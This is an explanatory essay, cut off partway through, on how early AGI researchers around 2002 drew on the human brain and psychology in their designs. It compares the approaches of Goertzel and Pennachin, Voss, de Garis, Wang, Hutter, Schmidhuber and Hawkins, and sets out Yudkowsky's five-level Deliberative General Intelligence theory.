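# How early AGI researchers modelled artificial minds on the human brain, and why AI safety researchers came to question it

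## What does it mean to model an artificial mind on the human one?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can learn and solve problems across many domains. Nobody had built one by 2002, when a small community of researchers and enthusiasts was drawing up designs, and the only general intelligence they could study closely was the human kind. Many therefore started from the brain or from psychologists' findings about thinking. Some of the same people also warned that an artificial mind would not want what people want. Whether those positions conflict depends on what "modelled on the human mind" means, and people used the idea in at least four ways.

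### Artificial intelligence in 2002

By 2002, AI worked within limits. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion in 1997. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, the AI researchers Hayes and Ford (1995) had already found AI techniques in cameras, copiers and battery rechargers, whose makers seldom advertised them as intelligent. They also considered expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to problems in one field, a huge technical success. Yet buyers and academics kept calling these systems "brittle", meaning that they failed outside their own field. Hayes and Ford pointed out that nobody complains about this in most machines. People complained about it in expert systems because they still expected AI to produce something like a person.

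Earlier attempts to build more general AI had mostly disappointed. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), the book that gave the new field its name, reviewed them. Most of the ambitious projects had belonged to symbolic AI, which stores knowledge as explicit statements and reasons over them using rules. The General Problem Solver broke a goal into subgoals until simple rules of thumb could deal with each. It solved puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, but it did not learn. Doug Lenat began Cyc in the mid-1980s to put all of human common sense into logical form, and trained staff were still typing it in when Goertzel and Pennachin wrote. They thought that Soar, Allen Newell's attempt at a unified theory of cognition, had become just a test bed for narrow theories in cognitive science, and that Japan's Fifth Generation project had failed because its engineering was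 not based on a theory of the mind.

Mainstream researchers drew a different lesson. Pei Wang, himself an AGI designer, recounted in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* how the field retreated to practical problems and single mental functions, and how for a long time researchers who spoke of "thinking machines" risked not being taken seriously. Goertzel and Pennachin compared the reputation of AGI work to that of perpetual motion. They objected to the retreat because, in their view, the best way to build one faculty in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside a complete mind, so solving many subproblems would not necessarily produce general intelligence. If they were right, a designer needed some picture of the complete mind before starting on the parts, and the human mind was the obvious place to look for one.

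### The mailing lists and the institute

Much of this discussion took place by email. In the 1990s the Extropians mailing list brought together what *a double feature on the extropians* calls "techno-optimist transhumanist libertarians". Transhumanists hope to overcome human limits through technology. The list's members included the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson. Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, was also a member but soon wanted something more practical. In *LIST*, his introduction to his own mailing list, Yudkowsky (1999) praised the Extropians for their "concentrated future shock" but repeated a complaint that they talked too little about what to do now.

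Another mailing list, SL4, carried its first message on 6 February 2000. The name stood for "shock level four", the most startling category of ideas about future technology. One participant recalled in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that AGI was the biggest subject there, and that members argued over whether it would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky said it would be dangerous.

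On 27 July 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its stated mission, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It became known chiefly for warning about AI only later. On 7 April 2002, SL4's readers learned of a draft by Yudkowsky, "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", which set out how a general intelligence might work.

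The draft was for Goertzel and Pennachin's book, which did not yet have a final title. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that the working title in about 2002 was "Real AI", which he thought was too provocative. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but found nothing better. Years later he learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase in 1997.

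### Four meanings of "human-like"

A person who calls an AI design human-like may mean any of these:

- The design copies the brain's physical workings. A simulation of every atom in a brain would be the extreme case.
- The design copies the mind's functional organisation, that is, its parts and what each does for the others. Keith Hoyes, a contributor to the 2007 book, wanted to build a digital mind around the simulation of three-dimensional scenes, because he took that to be the core of human thought.
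- Humans serve as the yardstick for ability or computing power. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, reserved the phrase "advanced artificial general intelligence" for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed".
- The speaker expects the machine to have human motives. Hayes and Ford detected this in the fear that a superhuman machine would also have superhuman political ambition.

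An artificial mind can copy the brain's physical workings more or less closely. Whole brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Goertzel and Pennachin had no doubt that an atom-by-atom copy was physically possible, and they found Ray Kurzweil's argument for a date between 2030 and 2050 reasonably convincing, though they called the approach little more than speculation at the time of writing. They also described progressively looser imitations. A designer can model neurons and the synapses that connect them, keep the brain's overall architecture but drop the neurons, or follow the mind as cognitive psychologists describe it and ignore the brain altogether. No sharp line separates the approaches that copy the brain from those that copy the mind.

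At the lower levels, a designer chooses a cognitive architecture, the fixed set of parts and processes (such as memory, perception and planning) from which a mind is built. Soar is one example. A cognitive architecture can follow human psychology closely or hardly at all, so the term doesn't imply a resemblance to people.

Using human intelligence as the standard for machines also has problems. The most famous version of this standard is the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine passes if a judge, conversing with it in writing, cannot tell it from a human being. Hayes and Ford noticed that the standard changes. In the Loebner competition, a public contest based on Turing's test, some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-made paragraphs of information. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports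 that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test decisively in 2025, by which time people were already asking for doctoral-level mathematics and prizewinning fiction. Goertzel and Pennachin had another objection. They preferred the term "artificial general intelligence" to "human-level intelligence" because people are good at some tasks and poor at others, which makes a human level hard to define for a machine built differently.

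### Accepting one meaning and rejecting another

Gubrud measured machines against the brain, but wrote in the same passage that they need not be modelled on it or be conscious. He expected real systems to be "only roughly anthropomorphic".

Yudkowsky's 2002 design took its levels of functional organisation from human thought, but he had reservations about imitating humans more closely. As Goertzel and Pennachin summarised it, he warned that designs too close to the brain, including neural networks, might waste the advantages of running on a computer. He also expected an artificial mind to lack the motives and biases that evolution left in people. He objected to using humans as the standard of measurement too, and one section heading in his chapter includes the phrase "'Human-Equivalence' as Anthropocentrism".

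Wang gives a careful account of how much these ideas differ. He describes an agent, human or computer, by three sequences: its percepts P (inputs), its internal states S, and its actions A (outputs). Anyone who calls a computer similar to a human must then say which of these sequences, or which relation between them, has to match. Wang distinguishes five answers, which roughly correspond to three of the four meanings.

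| Wang's perspective | What must be similar in computer and human | Nearest meaning of "human-like" |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | P, S and A, all three | The brain's physical workings |
| Behaviour | P and A, whatever the states in between | The yardstick, as in Turing's test |
| Capability | The answer a to a particular problem p | The yardstick, as ability |
| Function | The rule f that turns a problem into an answer, a = f(p) | Functional organisation, one faculty at a time |
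| Principle | The rule F that turns a whole history of percepts into a whole history of actions, A = F(P) | Functional organisation at its most abstract |

Progress on one row need not bring progress on another. A program may give the right answer by trying every possibility, which satisfies the capability row but resembles human thought in no other way. Structure looks most likely to bring progress on the other rows, since a faithful copy of a brain ought to act like the person it was copied from. Wang doubts even that, because human behaviour also depends on a human body and a human life. He includes brain simulations in the structure row because their makers judge them by their likeness to the brain, but excludes ordinary artificial neural networks because the brain only inspired them.

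None of the five perspectives focuses specifically on motives. Copying human behaviour in full would presumably copy some motives too, but a machine could match people in capability, or reason by the same abstract principle, and still pursue nothing that a person would consider worth having.

### Anthropomorphism

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to something non-human without evidence that it has them. If engineers one day emulate a vain person's brain, it would be reasonable to predict that the emulation will also be vain, because they copied it from that brain. But expecting a chess program to resent losing, only because people do, is anthropomorphism.

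Anthropomorphism is a mistake about what a machine is or will be like, so borrowing from humans is not in itself anthropomorphism. A designer who gives a program a short-term memory because people have one has made an engineering choice, which may be good or bad. In practice, though, the two do occur together. Goertzel and Pennachin, who were careful about the word "human-level", also wrote that an AGI program would control itself "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". They may have meant this loosely, but a program does not obviously need worries to solve problems across many domains.

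A designer who leaves out every human emotion may still make a subtler version of the mistake by assuming, without having looked at any alternative, that a mind must divide its work the way a human mind does. Asking whether the machine was supposed to have feelings would not reveal that assumption.

### Birds and aeroplanes

People on both sides of the argument compare building artificial minds to building aircraft. Birds were once the only model for heavier-than-air flight, as humans are for general intelligence, and inventors spent centuries copying them. Hayes and Ford cite a 1911 textbook on aircraft design that still included flapping wings, and an American patent for a feathered flying suit. They argue that progress came once engineers stopped imitating nature. In a later talk, Ford (2019) said the Wright brothers wanted to know about lift, stability and turning in the air, not about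 feathers. How much the brothers took from birds is disputed. Wang uses the comparison to separate two goals, "to fly" and "to fly as a bird". Both are legitimate, but an engineer who confuses them will reject good designs for not looking like a bird.

Hayes and Ford concede that when nobody knew how birds stayed up, it made good sense to copy as much as possible, "if only to find out what aspects were essential". This concession supports the other side just as well, because an AGI designer in 2002 could fairly claim to be in the same position. Goertzel and Pennachin describe Hoyes as reasoning in much the same way, that because one thinking machine already exists, designers should use as much of it as they can.

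The comparison with flight doesn't show which features of the human mind are essential to intelligence, as lift is to flight, and which are incidental, like feathers. A designer needs a theory of intelligence to distinguish them. Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson, in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, accept that every approach to AGI owes something to the human example, and say that the real issue is "where the similarity lies". They think a designer who borrows a human feature should be able to give a reason why all intelligent systems should have it, beyond the fact that humans do. This test is sensible, but it is hard to apply when humans are the only general intelligence anyone has examined.

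In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that in 2002 he had thought he was against anthropomorphic intelligence while he was "still looking to the human brain for inspiration". These positions need not conflict, since he had rejected human motives for an AI but kept the organisation of the human mind as a model. Yet he recounted this as his own mistake, which leaves open the question of what was wrong with using that model.

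## Which AGI designers of 2002 started from the brain, and why?

Yudkowsky's reliance on the human mind matters more if other designers shared it. The best place to check is *Artificial General Intelligence*, the 2007 book that includes his chapter. Apart from the introduction, it contains work by ten authors or teams.

The volume isn't a neutral sample, because Goertzel and Pennachin chose the contributors and included a system of their own, though they tried to bring in people who disagreed with them. Some of the material also dates from after 2002. Still, no other single volume covers so many of the field's early designs.

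### How much of the book was brain-based?

In their preface, Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that the book's systems "are not necessarily oriented towards emulating the human brain". Their introduction sorts approaches to AGI by how much they owe to people:

- Some take their main structures and processes from an attempt to model biological brains.
- Some use both the brain and the mind as guides. The editors put their own system here, along with Yudkowsky's.
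- Some owe much more to the mind than to the brain, such as Pei Wang's reasoning system.
- Some draw on almost nothing that scientists know about human intelligence, such as a problem solver by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber.

The editors placed only some chapters, as examples, but the rest are fairly easy to place. Hugo de Garis, who built what he called artificial brains, belongs with the brain modellers. Peter Voss, an entrepreneur with a prototype AGI, belongs near him, because the editors treat his design as the book's example of the neural-network approach, although his network does not closely imitate biological ones. Hoyes, with his simulated three-dimensional scenes, started from the mind. Marcus Hutter and Łukasz Kaiser started from mathematics, as Schmidhuber did. Vladimir Red'ko fits none of these groups, because he imitated evolution, using populations of simple agents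 that look for food, mate and pass on small neural networks.

Six of the ten designers produced a brain-based design in the broad sense, meaning one that takes its parts, organisation or learning rules from the human brain or mind. Four of those six gave the brain itself some role, and only de Garis set out to build a brain. So the claim that early AGI researchers modelled minds on the brain holds for most of this sample only if "the brain" includes psychology.

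### Building with simulated neurons

De Garis worked with artificial neural networks, which are nets of simulated brain cells. In the standard version that he described in Goertzel and Pennachin's book, each neuron receives signals S₁, S₂ and so on from its neighbours, multiplies each signal by a weight W, and adds up the results. It fires if the sum is greater than a threshold T:

S₁W₁ + S₂W₂ + … > T

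A network's behaviour depends on its weights and wiring. De Garis did not want to choose these by hand, so he used a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection. The program starts with a population of bit strings, each encoding a network. It scores every network on a task, deletes the low scorers, and copies the high scorers with small random changes. After hundreds of rounds, the surviving networks may do the task well. De Garis's first success was a network that made a pair of simulated stick legs walk.

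A Macintosh of the early 1990s was too slow to run more than about a dozen such networks usefully. De Garis therefore moved the process onto chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure by sending them a string of bits. He had to simplify his model, because an earlier three-dimensional version had needed more than 60,000 rules, far too many to build into electronics. In the simpler model, a neuron fills one cell of a cube 24 cells wide, and axons and dendrites (the fibres that carry signals out of a neuron and into it) grow through the neighbouring cells. Each signal is a single bit that raises or lowers a counter by 1 when it reaches the neuron, and the neuron fires when the counter passes a threshold, usually 2.

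The resulting CAM-Brain Machine used 72 chips and could evolve one network, or "module", in a few seconds. De Garis planned to combine up to 64,000 modules, with about 75 million neurons, to control a robot kitten called Robokitty. In one test, an evolved module followed a random target curve fairly well, but only for a limited time. Work on single modules had barely begun when his laboratory, Starlab in Brussels, went bankrupt in June 2001.

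De Garis modelled his machine's smallest parts on the brain, but not the overall plan. Human "brain architects" would decide what each of the 64,000 modules did and which ones to connect, and he thought this was probably the hardest part of the project. The casing was shaped like a slice of cortex, with a grey section for the circuit boards and a white one for the power supply, but the arrangement of the modules was not based on the brain's anatomy. He said he evolved the circuits because evolution could produce ones too complex for engineers to design. That reason would apply equally well to circuits that looked nothing like neurons.

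Voss (2002) rejected this approach in *Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter he posted online that August. He considered evolution an extremely inefficient way to design systems. Its products are opaque, so engineers have trouble debugging them or dividing the work between teams. No one had a single measure of general intelligence, either, that an evolutionary program could use to select the best designs.

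He was equally opposed to reverse-engineering the brain, and repeated the familiar comparison with birds and aeroplanes. A machine doesn't need the complexity that lets a brain grow from an embryo and repair itself. An engineered mind could also have abilities that a copy of a brain would lack, such as perfect recall on demand or a way to retrace its own reasoning. Yet he called the brain the only working example of high-level general intelligence, and "a crucial conceptual model of cognition".

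Voss borrowed from the brain at a fairly high level. His program stored everything it learned in one network, as linked patterns of features. Activating one pattern made related patterns easier to activate, an effect psychologists call priming. The network added detail where the data or the program's goals required it. Voss wanted to reach animal-level ability first and leave language and logic for later. He called pursuing language or robotics before then a "costly sideshow". He argued that small changes to an animal's mind had been enough to produce a human one, citing genetics, the short time evolution took and the way children develop.

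That evidence supports less than he wanted, because it suggests only that evolution needed few changes once it had produced an ape. Engineers start from computers, and they may find some human abilities easier to build than an ape's. Voss's own tests were modest. In one, the program would learn what a guarded building normally looks like and raise a yellow or red alert when something changed. In another, it would explore a simulated maze. He acknowledged that other programs had done such things many times, but he hoped to show that one system could learn all of them without being programmed for each task.

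Jeff Hawkins, founder of the handheld-computer company Palm, did not contribute to the book, but he took the brain more seriously than most of those who did. In *On Intelligence* (2004), written with the journalist Sandra Blakeslee, he started from the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle had proposed in 1978 that every region of the neocortex performs the same basic operation, because the regions look so alike. Hawkins thought this operation was prediction from memory. In his account, the cortex stores sequences of patterns and uses them to anticipate what comes next, which is why people notice at once if someone has moved the handle on their front door. Lower regions deal with quickly changing details, and higher regions deal with stable things such as faces and words. Predictions travel down this hierarchy, and whatever the lower regions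 failed to predict travels up.

Hawkins copied only part of the brain. He left out the older structures that govern emotions and drives, and he saw no need for a human body or humanlike behaviour. He also had some evidence that the cortex is a general learner. When experimenters rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, that part learned to process vision. This is good evidence that one kind of tissue can learn several jobs, but it doesn't rule out other mechanisms that could do the same.

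### Keeping the organisation and dropping the neurons

Goertzel and Pennachin's own system, Novamente, was a large program that they had designed in detail but only partly written. It stores knowledge as one network of nodes and links, and about two dozen processes work on that network at the same time. One process, for example, finds a cluster of similar nodes and creates a new node to represent it. The logical inference process can then reason about the cluster as a single thing. The designers took about two-thirds of Novamente from existing AI techniques and devised the rest themselves.

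Goertzel and Pennachin were emphatic that this was not an emulation of the brain. They did, however, draw up a table of correspondences:

| In the brain | In Novamente |
|---|---|
| A single neuron | Nothing |
| A group of closely connected neurons | A node |
| The bundle of synapses between two groups | A link |
| Neurons that tend to become active together | A "map", a set of nodes and links that act as a whole |
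| The hypothalamus, which regulates hunger and thirst | A process that tunes the system's settings, with built-in goals |
| The limbic system, which controls emotion and motivation | Nodes for feelings and goals |

They admitted that the likeness is weaker in how activity changes over time. Novamente relies heavily on probabilistic inference, which has no known counterpart in the brain. This did not worry them, because nobody understood how the brain works at that scale. But the same ignorance weakens the correspondences they did find, because matching a node to a group of neurons explains little about either if nobody knows how groups of neurons behave. The table also can't show that the design came from the brain, since the design came mostly from elsewhere.

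Novamente grew out of an earlier system, Webmind, which its designers had based more heavily on the human brain and mind. Although they were sympathetic to the brain as a model, they found it sensible to depart from it more often as they gained experience, because other methods ran more efficiently on the computers they had. Neither system achieved general intelligence, so this history doesn't show which approach would have worked in the end.

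Goertzel and Pennachin did keep one feature of human intelligence, its mixture of general and specialised abilities. They defined a system as having full general intelligence at complexity N if it can achieve any goal of complexity N in any environment of complexity N. People manage this only for small N. They can solve any reasonably simple problem, but they solve very complex ones mainly in areas such as vision, where the brain has specialised machinery. Goertzel and Pennachin guessed that any AGI with similarly limited resources would need the same mixture. They also worried that their list of requirements for an AGI, based partly on people, might be "a little too anthropomorphic".

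Wang went further. He defined intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has limited computing power, must work under time pressure, and must accept any new information or task it can represent. His program NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, is an attempt to build a reasoner that works under these conditions.

NARS represents knowledge as statements such as "raven → bird", which means roughly that a raven is a special kind of bird. It can derive "A → C" from "A → B" and "B → C". Each statement carries a number that records how far the system's past experience has confirmed it, and new evidence can change that number, so no statement is certain in the way a mathematical axiom is. If someone asks whether a dove is a bird, NARS may find a stored answer straight away, then keep looking for more evidence at a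 lower priority and revise the answer later.

A system like this ends up with some humanlike traits. For instance, it forgets, because it runs out of room and drops what it has used least or rated least important. Wang noted the resemblance to human memory, but he had not copied forgetting from people. He expected any adaptive system short of knowledge and resources, natural or artificial, to show many of the same phenomena. His argument is much better than pointing out that humans do the same, because other people can check whether the constraint produces the behaviour.

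Wang thought a model should omit whatever is irrelevant, so a good model of the brain is not a good model of the mind. In his view, even a perfect simulation of a brain's neurons would be a success for neuroscience and not for AI. He also rejected Turing's test, because an intelligent alien would fail it. He did use the human example to decide which principle counted as intelligence, though not to design the machine's parts. He wanted his definition to agree with ordinary usage, in which normal people are intelligent and most animals and machines are much less so.

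### Starting from mathematics

Schmidhuber complained in his chapter of Goertzel and Pennachin's book that most AI systems of the previous fifty years were very limited, relied on rules of thumb, or both. He wanted methods that he could prove to be optimal, and he didn't look to people for them. His Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, OOPS, tackles problems whose solutions are easy to check. It gives every possible program a probability and then runs the programs a little at a time, so that none receives more than its fair share:

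running time of a program ≤ its probability × total search time

OOPS saves each working program it finds, and later searches can reuse it. After practising on simpler tasks, OOPS learned a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which moving n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

Hutter's design, AIXI, is more abstract still. It weighs every environment that a computer could simulate, favouring the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer can run it. Hutter also described a bounded version limited to programs that are up to l bits long and run for up to t steps, but its computing time grows in proportion to t·2ˡ, so each extra bit of length doubles the time. He drew little on people as a source beyond pointing out that nearly every known aspect of intelligence, from creativity to language, can be described as pursuing a goal.

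The contributors did not agree that they were building the same thing. The editors observed that AIXI is not intelligent at all by Wang's definition, because it assumes unlimited resources. But AIXI and its bounded version are the most intelligent programs in the book by the editors' own definition, which concerns achieving complex goals.

| Designer | Taken from humans | Rejected | Stated reason |
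|---|---|---|---|
| De Garis | Neurons, axons, dendrites and synapses, much simplified | Designing each circuit by hand | Evolution can produce circuits too complex for engineers to design |
| Goertzel and Pennachin | Specialised regions; linked groups of concepts; learning from other people | Emulating the brain; simulating neurons | Other methods run better on ordinary computers |
| Voss | Associative memory and priming; progress from animal to human ability | Reverse-engineering the brain; evolving a design | Engineers can understand, debug and improve what they design themselves |
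| Wang | The principle of adapting with too little knowledge and too few resources | Simulating the brain; Turing's test; modelling one faculty at a time | A theory of intelligence should also cover minds unlike ours |
| Schmidhuber | Almost nothing | Rules of thumb without a theory behind them | Mathematics can show which search methods are optimal |
| Hutter | Almost nothing except the pursuit of goals | Any assumption about the environment except that a computer could simulate it | Maximising reward covers nearly every aspect of intelligence |
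| Hawkins | The structure of the neocortex and its supposed common operation | Emotions, a human body and humanlike behaviour | Prediction from memory is what makes the cortex intelligent |

### "The only proven, real general intelligence"

The plainest argument for copying people comes from an email discussion. Hales (2002), in *RE*, a message of 21 August, drew on what he described as decades of thinking and programming. His argument goes like this:

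1. The human mind is "the only proven, real general intelligence benchmark we have".
2. Removing any of its features from a design therefore takes the designer further from general intelligence.
3. So an AGI should be made of many cells working in parallel, as a brain is, and nobody should program it in the ordinary way.

The first step was true in 2002, but the second does not follow from it. One working mind shows that general intelligence is possible, but not which of that mind's features are necessary and which a builder can leave out, as aircraft builders left out feathers. Finding out requires comparing minds that have a feature with minds that lack it.

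A few such comparisons were available. Voss pointed out that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, were both highly intelligent. He concluded that an AGI could start with very limited senses and movement. These cases give his conclusion some support, though Keller could see and hear for her first year and a half, and Hawking could move normally until adulthood. But everyone who reasons does so with neurons, so comparing people can't show whether neurons are necessary.

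A designer who emulated a whole brain would not need to know which of its features were essential, because the emulation would include them all. But this wasn't possible in 2002. Goertzel and Pennachin noted that brain scanners could not yet combine the detail in space and time needed to follow a thought, and that scientists did not understand brain function well enough to simulate it. Everyone who borrowed from the brain therefore had to choose what to borrow. Hales, for example, insisted on parallel cells with a direct connection to the world, but did not mention hormones or sleep. The argument that "it is the only example we have" doesn't help a designer choose, because it applies equally to every feature of the brain.

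Hales had another reason to stay close to the human model. He asked designers to decide how much the machine's inner experience should resemble a person's, and he believed that human experience depends on what people are physically made of. Someone who wants a machine with humanlike experience has good reason to copy humans closely. But an AI can learn and solve problems across many domains without humanlike experience, or at least nobody in this debate showed otherwise. Much of Hales's case depends on treating humanlike experience and general problem-solving ability as the same goal.

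His argument lacks a premise linking ability to mechanism. Goertzel and Pennachin held that intelligence "is about what, not how", but allowed that the "what" might dictate the "how", since any sufficiently intelligent system might need certain structures and processes. They added that neither psychology nor AI was anywhere near confirming or refuting this. A cautious version of his argument still holds. When nobody knows what is essential, copying a feature is a reasonable bet if it takes few resources, though the Webmind team's experience suggests that it often took a lot of them.

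### Did earlier designs fail because they left things out?

Many AGI designers blamed the failures of earlier AI on building one mental faculty at a time. Wang gave the example of a program that finds analogies without perceiving anything, and so gives a distorted picture of how people find them. Tools that different teams build on different assumptions may also not fit together. Wang argued that if a single tangled mechanism produces all the faculties, building that mechanism may be easier than imitating any one of its effects.

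This may be right, but the failures are weak evidence for it. Several of the disappointing programs, including Soar, were modelled on human thought. In 1961, Newell and Simon described their General Problem Solver as "a program that simulates human thought". ACT-R, a cognitive architecture modelled even more deliberately on human psychology, reproduced human performance well on fairly narrow and simple tasks, but according to Goertzel and Pennachin, many critics doubted that it could support creative thinking on a large scale. A supporter can fairly reply that these programs copied the wrong things, or too few of them. But if every failed copy can be explained that way, the failures no longer count in favour of copying.

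The old programs also ran on slow computers, and many relied on knowledge that people had entered by hand. Any of these shared features could explain the results. Voss and Shane Legg wrote that AI's long-standing limits persisted mainly because researchers had abandoned general intelligence, not because they had tried it and failed. If so, the record provides little evidence about which approach to general intelligence works.

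The whole-mind designs also had no successes to set against the failures, so the case for building a complete mind rested on what its supporters expected. Goertzel and Pennachin acknowledged that none of the approaches in their book had yet been "terribly successful" as AGI. They estimated that only about a quarter of Novamente existed as code. Voss had a prototype.

### Learning without a brain

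Hales held that anyone who claimed to be building an AGI had failed if they wrote a single line of code that would be part of the finished, running mind. He compared such code to a cake recipe, which describes a cake but isn't one. He thought that a programmer who writes down what people know gives the machine a second-hand description of the world, not an understanding of its own. A real AGI, he believed, had to be "grown" or "trained", and the only acceptable programming was to create its cells and their behaviour.

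Nearly everyone in the book agreed that an AGI has to learn. Voss judged general intelligence by a system's ability to acquire knowledge and skills, rather than by how much it already knows and can do. Goertzel and Pennachin argued from childhood, observing that a human infant is not very intelligent and that one who grows up without other people never develops full human intelligence. They concluded that software and mathematics alone could not produce an AGI, and planned to teach Novamente through conversation and shared activity in simulated worlds.

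But Hales's ban on code doesn't follow from the need to learn. Voss wrote his system in C#, and Goertzel and Pennachin wrote theirs in C++, so both systems break the ban, although their designers meant them to learn from experience. Wang answered the general worry by arguing that a system need not inherit the properties of whatever it runs on. Computers work in binary and still handle decimal numbers, and NARS can hold uncertain, changeable beliefs while running on a machine that follows exact rules. The complaint about second-hand knowledge is a good objection to Cyc, whose staff typed in its facts, but a much weaker one to NARS, where the meaning of a term depends on the system's own experience.

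More importantly, a belief in learning is not a reason to copy the brain. Designers who took almost nothing from the brain were just as committed to learning. OOPS saves what it learns from one problem and uses it on the next. AIXI, a theoretical design with no part that resembles a neuron, starts with no knowledge of its particular environment and has to learn everything about it from the results of its actions.

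## How did an AI design taken from human psychology work?

Wang took one principle from human intelligence and Voss took a few features, such as priming, but Yudkowsky took most of his design from it. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) set out a theory called Deliberative General Intelligence (DGI), in which a mind forms concepts from sensory experience, combines concepts into thoughts, and strings thoughts together to solve problems. Yudkowsky wanted the theory both to describe people and to guide the design of an AI. He used "deliberation" to mean the process that people notice as an inner voice when they work through a problem. He thought this process carried out most of the substantive work of human intelligence and would probably be even more central in an AI.

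### A mind with organs

The theory starts from evolutionary psychology, which explains mental abilities as evolved adaptations, meaning traits that natural selection built because they helped ancestors reproduce. From the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, Yudkowsky took the idea that a complex adaptation must be nearly universal within a species. He imagined an eye that needs five genes, one each for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve. If each gene occurred independently in 20% of the population, very few people would have a complete eye:

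0.2⁵ = 1/3125

Natural selection can't maintain an organ that rarely works, so almost everyone should share the mind's complicated machinery. Yudkowsky wanted AI researchers to study this machinery, which separates a human from an amoeba, rather than the small differences that make one person cleverer than another.

He also expected the parts of a mind to depend on each other as organs do, so that removing one could stop the whole mind from working, not just make it less efficient. Because evolution has no foresight, it can add a new part only if that part is useful straight away, so each new ability rests on older ones that evolved for other reasons.

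The eye calculation explains why humans share a design, but it gives no reason to expect the same design in a machine. Engineers can install all five parts of an eye at once. Yudkowsky himself noted that human designers can plan ahead and make several changes together.

### Physics envy

Yudkowsky used the phrase "physics envy" for the hope that one simple process would explain intelligence, as a few equations explain much of physics. He thought this hope motivated most AI research in the field's first fifty years. Researchers would pick one feature of the mind, such as logic or parallel processing, and expect everything else to follow from it. They then treated each new idea as a rival to the last. For example, Doug Lenat's program EURISKO could revise its own rules of thumb, but later projects hardly reused its methods, apparently not even Lenat's own Cyc.

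He was also unimpressed by the claim that early neural networks had the brain's parallel architecture, and wrote that they had an earthworm's at most. Neural networks and genetic algorithms were popular partly because they work without a surrounding mind. He called them "generic", because a programmer can apply them to almost any problem, but not "general", because they make few problems much easier.

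This distinction became part of a longer argument with Goertzel. Goertzel (2002), in *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification*, defined a pattern in something as a simpler process that at least approximately produces it. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Patterns and intelligence*, instead required a pattern to give a useful approximation and take less computation to produce. He illustrated the difference with the chess computer Deep Blue and the world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue ran a much simpler process, so it had the stronger pattern by Goertzel's definition. But Kasparov played about as well while considering, by Yudkowsky's figures, 1.8 moves a second against the machine's 2 billion, so his patterns were far stronger by Yudkowsky's definition. (The usual figure for Deep Blue is about 200 million, which still supports the argument.)

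He illustrated a related mistake, leaving out the lower levels of a process, with an imaginary project to build "Artificial Addition". A computer adds two 32-bit numbers by applying rules to their individual bits. Suppose that a research team doesn't know this and stores every sum as a separate fact. Each number can take 2³² values, so the table needs this many entries:

2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹

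The team would conclude that addition requires an enormous amount of common-sense knowledge, and might recruit online volunteers to type it in. Yudkowsky thought many AI projects were in a similar position. A program that stores facts about travel needs a rule stating that anyone who goes from A to B and then from B to C has gone from A to C. A person can see this by picturing the journey.

He admitted that the analogy was somewhat unfair and didn't prove that real AI projects had failed for this reason. It also fits poorly with his complaint about physics envy. The addition team lacks a short rule for combining bits, which is the sort of simple principle he told AI researchers to stop looking for. The example supports his view that a designer must find the right level, but not that what happens at that level will be complicated.

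### The five levels

DGI has five levels, and each depends on the one below.

| Level | What it does | Human counterpart or evidence | Where an AI would get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Runs everything above it | Neurons and their wiring | Programmers write it |
| Sensory modalities | Turn raw input into features, and features back into mental images | Layers of feature detectors in the visual system | Programmers write most of it |
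| Concepts | Store what experiences have in common | Priming; some members of a category seem more typical than others | The AI learns them |
| Thoughts | Combine concepts to build or change a mental image | Imagining something activates the visual cortex | The AI invents them as it goes |
| Deliberation | Uses sequences of thoughts to explain, predict, plan and design | The inner narrative that people notice | It arises from thoughts and goals |

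At the code level, Yudkowsky worried mainly about fragility. One wrong bit can crash a program, whereas a small disturbance in a network of neurons usually makes it perform only slightly worse. He also warned that programmers are trained to turn their own thoughts about a problem directly into code. He thought this habit would produce a program that solves the problem, but not a mind that could have found the solution itself.

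A sensory modality is a sense together with the machinery that interprets it. In human vision, the retina first picks out contrasts between each spot and its surroundings. Later stages extract motion, orientation, colour and depth, and still later ones recognise objects. Yudkowsky took his best example of what this machinery is for from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who asked why people have three kinds of colour receptor. Three are too few to distinguish every natural surface, because surfaces vary in about five to seven independent ways. But researchers who measured natural light under 622 conditions found that it varies in only three: light to dark, yellow to blue, and red to green. Three receptors are just enough to correct for these changes, so fruit looks the same colour at noon and at sunset.

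Yudkowsky concluded that a modality's main job is to identify the same thing under different conditions. He wanted to give an AI a sense for computer code that would do this for programs. It might perceive two methods of calculating the Fibonacci numbers as the same algorithm, much as a person sees a tilted chess pawn as the same pawn.

The concept level was the hardest to design. A concept needs a stored pattern, which he called a kernel, that can do three things:

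- It has to recognise examples. The kernel for "red" must fit a tomato and not a lime.
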